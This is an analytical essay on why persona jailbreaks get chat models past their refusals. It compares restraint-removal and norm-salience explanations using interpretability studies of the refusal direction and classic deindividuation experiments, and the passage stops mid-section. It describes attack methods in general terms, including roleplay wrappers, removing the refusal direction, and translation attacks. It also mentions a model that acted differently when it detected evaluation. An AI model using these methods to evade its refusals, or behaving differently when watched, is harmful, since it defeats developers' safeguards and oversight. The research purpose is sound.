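# Do persona jailbreaks remove a model's restraints or make other norms salient?

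## What a persona attack is and how chat models come to refuse

A persona attack, or persona jailbreak, is a prompt that assigns a chat model a character in order to get help the model would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak is any input that gets past a model's refusals. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked without a persona. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

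There are two possible explanations for why persona jailbreaks work. On the restraint-removal view, a persona weakens the model's restraints, whatever the character's values. On the norm-salience view, a persona makes the character's own norms more salient, and the model acts on them.

Which explanation is right matters for defence. If any role loosens restraint, nurse and librarian roles are risky as well as gangster roles, and developers should work on making refusal hold under every role. If the model follows the character's norms, the gangster role is the problem and the nurse role might even make the model safer. Developers can hardly forbid roles altogether, because companies also use role conditioning (assigning a model a role through its prompt, for good or bad ends) to set up tutors and game characters.

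### The parts of a persona attack

Suppose a library instructs its chat model not to reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is in one of them, and the model declines to say. The reader then asks it to speak as an indiscreet old bookseller, sets the scene on the shop's last evening before it closes for good, and asks for the answer as a reminiscence. This time the model names the murderer.

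The reader kept the request the same but added a character (the bookseller, with a taste for gossip), a fictional scenario (the shop's last evening) and instructions on how to answer (a reminiscence, in the bookseller's voice). Any of these might have led the model to comply. Perhaps the character's taste for gossip mattered, or perhaps the model would have answered just as freely as a scrupulous bookseller, because a reminiscence leaves no obvious place for a refusal.

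In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four roleplay wrappers, divided each into persona, scenario and response instructions, and tested all eight combinations of including or omitting these parts. They also paired every harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. They found that a part that had little effect alone could matter a good deal when the others were present. An experiment that tests only the complete wrapper therefore cannot show that the character caused the result. This is a problem for both views, because both are claims about what the character does.

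### How a model learns many characters and then one

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. People wrote that text, and it is easier to predict what someone will write next if you have some idea of who they are. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour.

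*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character wants and believes. The training objective does not favour honest characters over schemers, and a model that could write only honest ones would predict a lot of fiction and a fair amount of history badly.

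Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a model that had been through the second stage of training completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governorship of Florida, an executive order and some remarks on the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. The other model, Tülu 3 405B, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

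That second stage is post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model practises on examples in question-and-answer form until the markers that open its turn are enough to make it respond like an assistant. Next comes preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The chat model learns to refuse through this process, because developers reward helpful and accurate answers and penalise harmful ones. The result is the default persona, the helpful assistant character that a chat model shows when no other role is assigned, and which refuses some requests.

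According to the persona selection model, set out by Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one character, the assistant, but the model can still write many others. Lu and colleagues locate the assistant at one end of a measurable "Assistant Axis". It is therefore unclear whether post-training taught the model to refuse no matter which character is speaking, or taught it that the assistant is someone who refuses.

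### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers often cannot distinguish those possibilities by behaviour alone, so they also look inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recurs in this research, the list has 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that tracks a concept such as refusal or harmfulness. The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

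The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take three harmful and three harmless requests with these invented activations:

| Request | Activation | Score along the direction | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Harmful B | (5, 7) | 8.6 | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Harmful C | (6, 6) | 8.4 | (0.96, −0.72) |
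| Harmless D | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Harmless E | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Harmless F | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

The activations average (5, 6) for the harmful requests and (2, 2) for the harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means direction, r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. A request's score is the sum of its activation's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of r̂. For B, this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6. Every harmful request scores above 6 and every harmless one below 4.

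Steering means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. Adding r to harmless request E moves it from (2, 3) to (5, 7), the same point as harmful request B. If the model's later layers rely on this direction, they will now treat E as they treat B. Removing a direction subtracts the part of an activation that lies along it, so x becomes x − (x · r̂) r̂. As the last column of the table shows, this moves B and E to the same point, so no later computation could distinguish them. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions survive the removal, so information about the request's topic and language remains available.

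A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. It too can yield a direction, but often a different one, because it gives more weight to dimensions that reliably separate individual cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods at separating refusals from wrong answers in one small model. The cosine between the resulting directions was 0.46, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two papers that report "the refusal direction" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

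A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an internal feature whose strength distinguishes persona attacks from benign prompts with a score of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the model represents persona attacks as a distinct class. Testing whether the feature causes the harmful answer requires steering the model with it or removing it.

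### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this research in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which applied the difference-in-means calculation to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the user's words and the answer. This gave many candidate directions, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions.

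They then removed the direction, and models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, was asked for three benefits of yoga and declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the tests suggested that the direction was both necessary for refusal and sufficient to produce it. Its name may be imprecise, though. The calculation contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so the vector could also carry some recognition of harm.

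Work since 2025 finds that refusal has several dimensions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found directions that barely affect one another when removed, which points to partly separate mechanisms. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that call for a refusal or trigger one by mistake. The prompts ranged from requests for help with crime to questions too vague to answer. Typical cosines between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and of benign prompts in nearly the same proportion, and the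 choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. In two small models, one dimension was enough to switch safety refusals on and off, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. A single direction can thus control safety refusal without fully accounting for it, and a persona that lowers refusal need not do so through the direction Arditi and colleagues found.

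### Counting refusals and harmful answers

A refusal declines the request, while harmful compliance gives the harmful help requested. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that result in harmful compliance under a given condition. If a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 60 refusals, 25 cases of harmful compliance and 15 gibberish answers, the attack success rate is 25%. A researcher who counted everything other than a refusal would report 40%, because that count includes the gibberish.

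Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how inaccurate this keyword matching can be. They tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% according to a stricter judge. On one of the models, 31 of 50 answers had merely translated the request back into English.

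The stricter judge followed the rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), marking whether an answer refuses and then rating how convincing and specific it is. In Mu's comparison, results from that rubric matched human labels for 89.5% of the answers in one dataset and 93.0% in another. That agreement is high enough to establish the gap that Lu and colleagues measured, but a five-point difference between two personas is much less certain.

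Persona attacks pose their own labelling problem because the model may answer inside a story. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) sensibly counts a fictional answer as compliance if it contains the harmful specifics, and as refusal if it stays on the topic but leaves them out. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. More generally, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it validly.

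Incoherent answers need to be counted separately, especially when researchers steer a model, because pushing activations too far produces repetition or nonsense. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona and gave it 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the answers actually complied, and 56.2% were degenerate. A reader could mistake the drop in refusals for a near-total loss of restraint, or the same answers' StrongREJECT score of 7% for safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) guards against both misreadings by keeping incoherent answers in the total, leaving them out of the harmful count, and not treating a low harmful count as proof that a model is safe.

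## The view that a persona removes restraint

People who behave well alone and under their own names may behave badly in a crowd or behind a mask. The classical explanation in psychology is deindividuation, a loss of self-awareness and accountability that weakens a person's restraint. On this account, a mask lets people act on wishes they already had without giving them new ones. The restraint-removal view holds that a persona affects a chat model in a similar way. Pre-training gave the model the knowledge it needs to answer a harmful request, post-training taught it to hold back, and the persona weakens that restraint.

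### From crowds to small groups

The idea goes back to *The Crowd* (1895), in which the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that people in a crowd feel invincible. He thought the crowd's anonymity removes the sense of responsibility that normally controls them. *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory from there. Le Bon believed that a collective mind, open to suggestion and swayed by a leader, replaced each member's conscious personality. He also believed that suggestion could make a crowd heroic as well as criminal. In his account, people lose their restraint, and something in the situation then determines what they do. Deindividuation theorists concentrated on the loss of restraint.

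Festinger, Pepitone and Newcomb (1952) coined the term "deindividuation" and tested the idea in the laboratory. They defined it as a state in which group members do not pay attention to one another as individuals and do not feel singled out. In this state, they argued, inner restraints weaken and people do things they would usually stop themselves from doing. They asked groups of students at the University of Michigan to discuss their feelings about their parents. The students first read an invented text claiming that most people deeply resent at least one parent, and that those who deny it most hate their parents most. After the discussion, they saw ten sentences, five of which group members had actually said, and tried to recall who had said what. Groups that expressed more hostility towards parents made more mistakes about who had spoken, and their members liked the group more.

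This was a correlation, and a heated conversation could itself make it harder to remember who said what. The invented text had also described to the students what an honest person would say about their parents, so a student who spoke bitterly may have been meeting that expectation without losing any restraint.

### Zimbardo's hooded participants

In 1969 the American psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned the idea into a causal model. According to Vilanova and colleagues, the model starts with conditions such as anonymity, shared responsibility, a large group, strong arousal or an altered state of consciousness. These conditions make people observe themselves less and care less about how others judge them. This weakens their usual controls and releases the behaviour those controls had inhibited. Zimbardo expected this behaviour to be impulsive, intense, self-reinforcing and unresponsive to the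 cues that would normally guide it.

That last feature matters most for persona attacks. If restraint is gone, it should make little difference whether the victim is pleasant or unpleasant or, by the same reasoning, whether a model is playing a gangster or a nurse.

Zimbardo (2004) describes his first experiment, on women students in groups of four, in *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil*. Half the groups wore clothes that concealed their appearance and had numbers instead of names. The others were called by name, and the experimenters made them feel unique. Each woman then gave what she believed were painful electric shocks to two other women, whom she could see and hear through a one-way mirror. A recorded interview had presented one victim as kind and the other as selfish and prejudiced. The participants did not actually shock anyone.

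The anonymous women gave both victims twice as much shock as the identifiable women did. Over the 20 trials, the identifiable women came to shock the pleasant victim less than the unpleasant one, while the anonymous women increased their shocks to both. Vilanova and colleagues add that a participant's opinion of the victim affected how long she pressed the button only if she was identifiable. Zimbardo's model predicts this pattern, which goes beyond a simple rise in aggression.

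Zimbardo then repeated the test with Belgian soldiers and got the opposite result. Some soldiers wore large hoods, sat in dim individual cabins, and saw the other hooded members of their group on closed-circuit television. Other soldiers heard their names used and saw one another's faces. Zimbardo also varied whether soldiers could see the victim, and expected the longest shocks from hooded soldiers who could not see the victim. Instead, the hooded soldiers gave the shortest shocks, while the identifiable soldiers gave the longest, lengthened them as the trials went on, and reported more satisfaction afterwards.

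Zimbardo argued that the hood had made the soldiers anxious and self-conscious rather than deindividuating them, because they spent their working lives in uniform among comrades and were now in a strange costume in a solitary cabin. The hooded men did report more fear and tension, even before the shocks began, which gives some support to an explanation he devised after the fact. But if he is right, anonymity can make people either more or less self-conscious, so researchers can't predict its effect from the situation alone and have to measure people's inner state.

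Zimbardo later stated the conclusion more simply. In the 2004 chapter he mentions extensions of the experiment with military personnel, but not that the Belgian soldiers had behaved the opposite way. He then concludes that anything that makes people feel anonymous creates the potential for evil acts "if the situation gives permission for violence". That condition is a large concession, because permission is a matter of norms.

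The chapter also cites evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1974 Scott Fraser arranged a Halloween party at which schoolchildren played games without costumes, then in costume, then without again, for about an hour each time. Aggression more than doubled when the children put on costumes, even though aggressive play left them with fewer tokens to exchange for gifts. It fell below its starting level when they took the costumes off. In the same year, the anthropologist John Watson compared 23 societies. Of the 15 whose warriors changed their appearance before battle, 12 were among the most destructive towards their enemies, compared with one of the eight whose warriors did not.

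Both findings are consistent with a loss of restraint, but neither comparison separates concealment from taking on a role. War paint hides a man's face and also marks him as a warrior, and a child in a pirate costume has a pirate to imitate. Johnson and Downing tried to separate the two in 1979 by using contrasting costumes. Persona attacks raise the same problem because one prompt both displaces the default persona and supplies a new character.

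### Stealing at Halloween

Zimbardo also tested women on their own, and anonymity reduced the shocks they gave. Anonymity may therefore weaken restraint only in a group. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) tested this in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, with 1,352 children trick-or-treating at 27 homes in Seattle.

At each home a woman told the children to take one sweet each and then left the room. A bowl of pennies and nickels stood beside the sweets, and an observer watched through a peephole in a decorative backdrop. In the identifiable condition, the woman asked each child's name and address and repeated them aloud. In the anonymous condition she asked nothing, and she did not know the children because she did not live in the house. Children took part alone or in whatever group they arrived with. The woman also told some groups that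 the smallest child would be responsible if any extra sweets went missing, which was expected to make the others feel less responsible.

The researchers counted a child as stealing if he or she took extra sweets, money or both. They excluded children whose parents were in the room and large groups that the woman stayed with, which left 1,039 children.

| Condition | Children | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
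| Alone, identifiable | 40 | 7.5% |
| Alone, anonymous | 42 | 21.4% |
| Group, identifiable | 384 | 20.8% |
| Group, anonymous | 297 | 57.2% |
| Group, smallest child responsible, all identifiable | 57 | 10.5% |
| Group, smallest child responsible, only that child identifiable | 139 | 27.3% |
| Group, smallest child responsible, all anonymous | 80 | 80.0% |

Anonymity raised stealing by 36 percentage points among children in groups but by only 14 among children who were alone. Of the children who were alone, nine of the 42 who were anonymous stole, compared with three of the 40 who were not, and this difference was not statistically significant. Children in groups also often copied one another. In 83.3% of the anonymous groups where the first child to reach the bowl stole, at least one other child then stole too.

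Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the first child in each group had nobody to copy. First children stole in 57.7% of the 104 anonymous groups and 23.1% of the 130 identifiable ones. The study's main significance tests treat every child as independent, even though children in the same group influenced one another. Counting only the first child in each group avoids this problem, and the gap is almost as large.

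The results on responsibility are harder for the theory to explain. It predicts that making the smallest child responsible would free the others to steal. When everyone was anonymous, stealing did rise, to 80%. But when everyone was identifiable, it fell to half the rate in identifiable groups where no child was made responsible. Diener and colleagues suggest that in the anonymous groups the announcement showed the children that even the responsible child could not be caught. In the identifiable groups, it may have reminded them that taking extra was wrong or that a friend would get into trouble. On this reading, the children were considering the consequences rather than acting on impulse.

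The researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of deindividuation apart from the stealing it was supposed to explain. They also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the children had lost an internal control, such as self-awareness, or had only escaped an external one. The following year, in a literature review titled *Deindividuation* (1977), Diener concluded that research had failed to confirm that deindividuation causes antisocial behaviour.

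A later Halloween experiment tested the converse of Zimbardo's model, that responsibility improves conduct. In *Personal Responsibility and Altruism in Children*, researchers asked 177 trick-or-treaters in groups of two to five to give some of their sweets to children in hospital. They made no child, one child or every child responsible for the amount. Personal responsibility made children more likely to give and led them to give more sweets. Children were therefore less generous when they were less accountable, much as children in the anonymous groups in Seattle had stolen more. This supports the claim that accountability sustains good conduct in general, though giving less is not the outburst that Zimbardo described.

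### Public and private self-awareness

Self-awareness offered a way to fill the gap. People who are paying attention to themselves tend to compare their behavior with their own standards and feel uncomfortable when they fall short, while people whose attention is elsewhere don't make the comparison. In a 1976 study described by Vilanova and colleagues, Diener and Wallbom tested this idea with an anagram task. The experimenter told psychology students to stop after five minutes but stayed away for ten, while a hidden observer recorded who kept working. Some students faced a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice. The others could not see themselves and heard strangers' voices. In the first group 7% cheated, compared with 71% in the second.

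Both groups of students had the same opportunity to cheat and the same reason to think nobody was watching, but one group had more reminders of themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence for an internal control than anything in the Halloween study, and it suggests that a person can lose some restraint without joining a crowd. In 1979, Beaman and colleagues tested the effect of self-awareness on trick-or-treaters. A psychology blog post, *Where there is no imagination, there is no horror*, reports that only 9% took extra sweets in that study.

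Prentice-Dunn and Rogers (1982) then divided self-awareness into public self-awareness, which is attention to how one appears to others, and private self-awareness, which is attention to one's own thoughts, feelings and standards. A burglar who checks the street for cameras has plenty of public self-awareness, and he may break in deliberately if he finds no cameras. A football supporter swept into a fight may have lost self-awareness altogether.

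There are thus two routes to bad behaviour. On the public route, anonymity or shared responsibility leads people to expect no consequences, so they choose to do what they would otherwise avoid. On the private route, noise, excitement or absorption in a group draws people's attention outwards, and they stop checking their conduct against their own standards. Their self-regulation then weakens and they act on impulse. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers used the word deindividuation only for the private route, because it is the only one in which people lose control over their own behaviour.

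To separate the effects of accountability and attention, researchers had 48 male students do a task that involved giving fake shocks. They lowered accountability for some students by telling them that they would never meet the victim and that nobody would record the shock levels. They turned some students' attention outwards with group conversation, dim light and loud rock music, while the others worked alone in a bright, quiet room and were repeatedly told to focus on their own thoughts. Low accountability and outward attention each increased the shocks. As predicted, questionnaires linked accountability to public self-awareness and attention to private self-awareness. However, the sample was small, and loud music and conversation change much more than where a student's attention goes.

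The best evidence that anonymity can increase aggression regardless of norms comes from *A Test Between Deindividuation and Emergent Norm Theories of Crowd Aggression* (1982). Emergent norm theory holds that a crowd develops its own norm and that members follow it when others can see them. It therefore predicts the most aggression when people can identify one another and the norm is aggressive. Participants in the experiment could inflict loud noise on people taking part in a discussion. The researchers showed each group a made-up average response to make its members believe that either an aggressive or a lenient norm had developed.

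Anonymous participants chose louder noise than identifiable ones, and they chose equally loud noise whichever norm they had seen. Their ratings of their own state suggested that anonymity worked partly through deindividuation and partly through freedom from accountability. This is very close to the evidence the restraint-removal view needs, although the norm was a false average, which conveys much less than a whole character. The classical theory has less support in the wider literature. According to Vilanova and colleagues, a 1998 meta-analysis found only small and inconsistent effects of reduced private self-awareness.

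### Safety training as an inhibition

Safety training resembles an inhibition in that it comes late and leaves most of what the model learnt earlier in place. A model that declines to explain something is often still able to. In Arditi and colleagues' study, models answered harmful requests once the refusal direction was removed, without further training.

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gave an influential early account of how such an inhibition fails. It studied models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives agree on most requests, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or producing unlikely text. Wei and colleagues called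 this failure competing objectives. They distinguished it from mismatched generalisation, in which a request takes a form that the model can understand but that safety training did not cover. They did not expect larger models to solve the problem of competing objectives by themselves, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do.

The library's chat model shows how a persona could create such a conflict. To play the indiscreet bookseller fully, it has to name the murderer, against the library's instruction. Naming the murderer also makes the text more plausible, since gossips in stories rarely keep a secret when someone asks for it.

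Competing objectives and deindividuation are slightly different ideas. Suppose the reader's question pulls the model towards answering with a strength of 3, and the library's rule pulls it towards refusing with a strength of 5. Without a persona, the model refuses. If the bookseller role works through competing objectives, it might add a pull of 4 towards answering. The model then names the murderer, by 7 to 5, although the pull towards refusing is as strong as before. If the role works through deindividuation, it might add nothing but cut the pull towards refusing from 5 to 2, so the model names the murderer by 3 to 2.

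Real models don't necessarily add up pressures in this way, but researchers could look inside a model for whether the persona outweighs restraint or weakens it. The persona's effect matches deindividuation only if it weakens restraint.

The case in which a restraint is outweighed may even favour the rival view, that a persona makes other norms salient. Playing an indiscreet bookseller pushes the model towards naming the murderer because indiscretion is part of the character, whereas a scrupulous bookseller would not have this effect and might make the model more likely to refuse. The competing-objectives explanation therefore supports the restraint-removal view only where the pressure comes from something all roles share, such as the instruction to stay in character or an answer format that leaves no room for refusal.

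By 2026 researchers were making the argument in terms of characters. If refusing is a habit of the assistant character, as the persona selection model allows, a prompt that moves the model away from that character may also stop it from refusing. Zhong and Li state this dependence in their title, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, but their steering experiment supports the restraint-removal view less than it seems to. It produced many degenerate answers, and it used a compliant persona, which is by definition disposed to agree to requests. A persona without that disposition might have kept refusing.

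Put this way, both views tie refusal to a character, so they are closer than the psychology suggests. They still disagree about what happens when the model leaves that character. On the restraint-removal view, its behavior depends on how far it has moved from the assistant, whereas the norm-salience view holds that it depends on which character the model has moved to.

### How far the analogy goes

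Some parts of the human theory have no obvious counterpart in a model. A chat model that plays a bookseller has not hidden its name from anyone and is not part of a crowd. In the Halloween study, anonymity had little effect on children who came alone, which weakens the parallel further. Accountability is also a doubtful parallel, because developers penalised harmful answers during training, and a persona prompt does not remove a penalty that the model would otherwise face.

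Private self-awareness is a better parallel. Diener and Wallbom's students cheated when little around them reminded them of their own standards. A long persona prompt might have a similar effect if it fills the context with the bookseller, the shop and the last evening, and includes little associated with the assistant. The model need not be conscious for this to happen, as long as refusal depends on internal features that the default persona normally keeps active and other roles leave weak.

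Fiction could also reduce restraint, somewhat as shared responsibility does among people. Novelists write dialogue for murderers without approving of murder, and pre-training text contains a lot of such dialogue. A model may have learnt that a character's words are a poor guide to the writer's views, and may therefore apply fewer of the assistant's limits to a character's speech. That would loosen restraint for every fictional speaker, including the scrupulous bookseller. The fictional scenario would then matter at least as much as the character, which an experiment can test by changing one and keeping the other.

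The classical theory generally assumes an impulse awaiting release, such as the Seattle children's desire for sweets. In a chat model, training to be helpful and to follow instructions can supply that impulse, so the view does not require the model to have a hidden wish to do harm. If the restraint fails, the model treats a dangerous request like any other and tries to give a good answer.

The view has to assume that restraint is separable from knowledge of harm. The trick-or-treaters had heard the rule a moment earlier, and those who took a handful presumably still knew it. Likewise, if the view is right, a model under a persona should still represent a harmful request as harmful but fail to refuse it. If the persona instead made the request look harmless to the model, the model would have nothing to restrain, and its failure would be in not recognising the harm.

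The view also implies that a persona weakens restraint whatever the character's values. In its strict form, the scrupulous bookseller should give away the murderer's name about as often as the indiscreet one. In a milder form, any role loosens restraint to some extent, and a character with bad values makes harmful answers more likely still. The milder form is easier to believe and harder to refute, but it is still wrong if a model refuses as reliably when it plays an upright character as when it plays no character at all.

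## The view that a persona makes other norms salient

The norm-salience view holds that a persona makes salient what a chat model has learnt about how such a character behaves. If the character is a gangster, the result can look like a loss of restraint. Similarly, a nurse who puts on her uniform starts to behave as nurses do. She may ask strangers questions she would never ask at a dinner party, but nobody would conclude that the uniform had weakened her self-control.

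The human version of this idea grew out of the failures of classical deindividuation theory. In one of Zimbardo's experiments, for example, hooded soldiers gave shorter shocks than soldiers he could identify. The main form of the idea is SIDE, the social identity model of deindividuation effects. In both theories, anonymity changes how people behave in groups, but SIDE predicts that it makes them conform more closely to the norms of whichever group identity is salient, meaning uppermost in their minds.

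### From social identity to SIDE

SIDE builds on two earlier theories, which Vilanova and colleagues summarise. According to social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner published in 1979, people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Each group has rules about how to think and behave. Someone who follows those rules keeps her personality, but its collective side becomes more prominent and its individual side less so.

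Self-categorisation theory, which Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, explains when this happens. A psychologist chatting with old friends thinks of herself as an individual with her own habits and opinions. If she spends the next morning arguing with a room full of lawyers, she is more likely to think of herself as a psychologist, notice what she shares with other psychologists, and follow what she takes to be their norms. *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2001) explains that this influence comes from how a person defines herself, so it can affect someone who is alone and unobserved.

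In the 1980s Stephen Reicher applied these ideas to crowds. He distinguished general everyday norms from the norms of a particular group in a given situation, and argued that behavior that looks lawless to outsiders may follow the crowd's own norms. For example, football supporters who shout insults at the visiting team are following the norms for supporters in a stadium, and most of them would be appalled if someone shouted the same insults at the ambulance crew.

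SIDE also explains how anonymity can increase conformity. When people who already share a salient group identity cannot see one another, they have less to tell them apart, so they pay less attention to personal differences and more to the group. They identify with it more strongly and so conform more to its norms, whether those are aggressive, generous or businesslike. The SIDE term for this shift is depersonalisation. Without a shared identity, anonymity does not have this effect. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, stress that depersonalisation is very different from deindividuation, because a depersonalised person still regulates her behaviour, by the group's standards, while a deindividuated person stops regulating it.

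Besides this cognitive side, SIDE has a strategic side, which concerns what people dare to do in front of an audience. Employees who all think a new rule is foolish may obey it while the manager is in the room and ignore it when she leaves. Their norms stay the same, and only the risk of breaking the rule changes. Postmes and colleagues describe such obedience as compliance with a powerful outside group, and distinguish it from true influence, in which people privately accept a norm.

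The two sides are easy to confuse in practice. Masked rioters may break windows because the masks make them feel more like part of the crowd, or because the police cannot identify them. The second explanation is much like the public route to bad behaviour that Prentice-Dunn and Rogers described, so an experiment that hides people both from one another and from the authorities cannot distinguish SIDE from its rival.

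The cognitive side matters more for chat models, because a persona prompt usually changes who the model is speaking as but not its audience. An audience can still affect a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents saying that it had a certain coding habit only under evaluation. The model then showed the habit when it could tell that someone was evaluating it.

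### Nurses and Klan robes

Johnson and Downing (1979), in *Deindividuation and valence of cues*, gave 60 women students one of two costumes, a nurse's uniform or a robe like those of the Ku Klux Klan. Each woman could then raise or lower the strength of the electric shocks that a stranger would supposedly receive in a study of learning, though no shocks were actually given. According to PsyPost, the experimenters told each participant that she belonged to a group in the same costume whose other members were sitting in separate cubicles, though there were no other members.

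Photographs of people in the same costume hung in each cubicle. In the identifiable condition, names appeared under the photographs and beside each person's chosen shock. The anonymous condition left out the names, so nobody could tell who had chosen which shock. Zimbardo's model predicts stronger shocks under anonymity, whatever the costume. If anonymity instead makes people more responsive to the norms around them, it should lead the women dressed as nurses to choose weaker shocks and the women in robes to choose stronger ones.

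The women in nurses' uniforms chose weaker shocks than those in robes. Johnson and Downing found no overall effect of anonymity, but its effect depended on the costume. Anonymity made the women dressed as nurses choose weaker shocks, a statistically significant change. Those in robes chose stronger shocks when anonymous, but the difference was not significant. Vilanova and colleagues describe the anonymous participants as giving stronger shocks in general, which doesn't match the original report.

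The experiment's result was asymmetrical, though textbook accounts often present it as symmetrical. It gives good evidence that anonymity can improve conduct when the surrounding norms are kind, which is a serious problem for the classical theory. But the evidence that anonymity worsens conduct when the norms are cruel, which is the case that corresponds to a persona attack, is weak. With 60 people spread over four conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

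A student wearing a Klan robe and seated at a shock machine may also guess from the costume what the experimenter expects of her. Still, in one respect this study is closer to role conditioning than any study of a real crowd. The participants had not joined the Klan or trained as nurses. The experimenter assigned them the role, and they knew roughly what such people were like.

### Sixty earlier experiments

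The case for SIDE became much stronger with *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 60 earlier studies. Many of these studies came from researchers testing the classical theory, which predicted that anonymity, large groups and reduced self-awareness would all lead people to break general social norms.

Vilanova and colleagues report that anonymity among group members and group size had small, inconsistent but statistically significant effects of this kind. The link with the norms of the immediate situation was strong. Under conditions meant to deindividuate them, participants became more responsive to the situation's norms, the opposite of what Zimbardo had expected.

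Anonymity towards people outside the group consistently increased norm-breaking, and so did reduced public self-awareness. This fits SIDE's cognitive side less well, but its strategic side can explain it, since people who hold a deviant norm will act on it more freely when outsiders cannot identify them. The view that accountability restrains people predicts the same result.

The meta-analysis also depends on judging what the norm was in each study. Most of the original experimenters had not tried to create one, so somebody had to infer it afterwards. If a scientist in a white coat asks participants to give a stranger electric shocks, the norm might be to give them, because the scientist wants them, or to hold back, because decent people do not hurt strangers. A theorist who can choose the norm after seeing the results can explain nearly any pattern.

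Postmes and colleagues pointed out that no earlier study of anonymity in online groups had directly manipulated the group's norm. The 1982 experiment with loud noise had manipulated a norm face to face, using made-up averages, but anonymous participants ignored it. Support for SIDE therefore required an experiment in which the researchers chose the norm in advance and anonymous people followed it.

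### Planting a norm

Postmes and colleagues ran two such experiments. In the first, 75 students spent ten minutes unscrambling sentences, which were about efficient, rational work for some groups and about warmth and support for others. None of the students later connected this task with the rest of the session. To give their members a common identity, groups of three or four then competed against each other at estimating the number of black squares on a screen. Finally, the members of each group discussed by text message how an overstretched hospital should cope with its patients. In the identifiable condition, their photographs appeared at the top of the screen.

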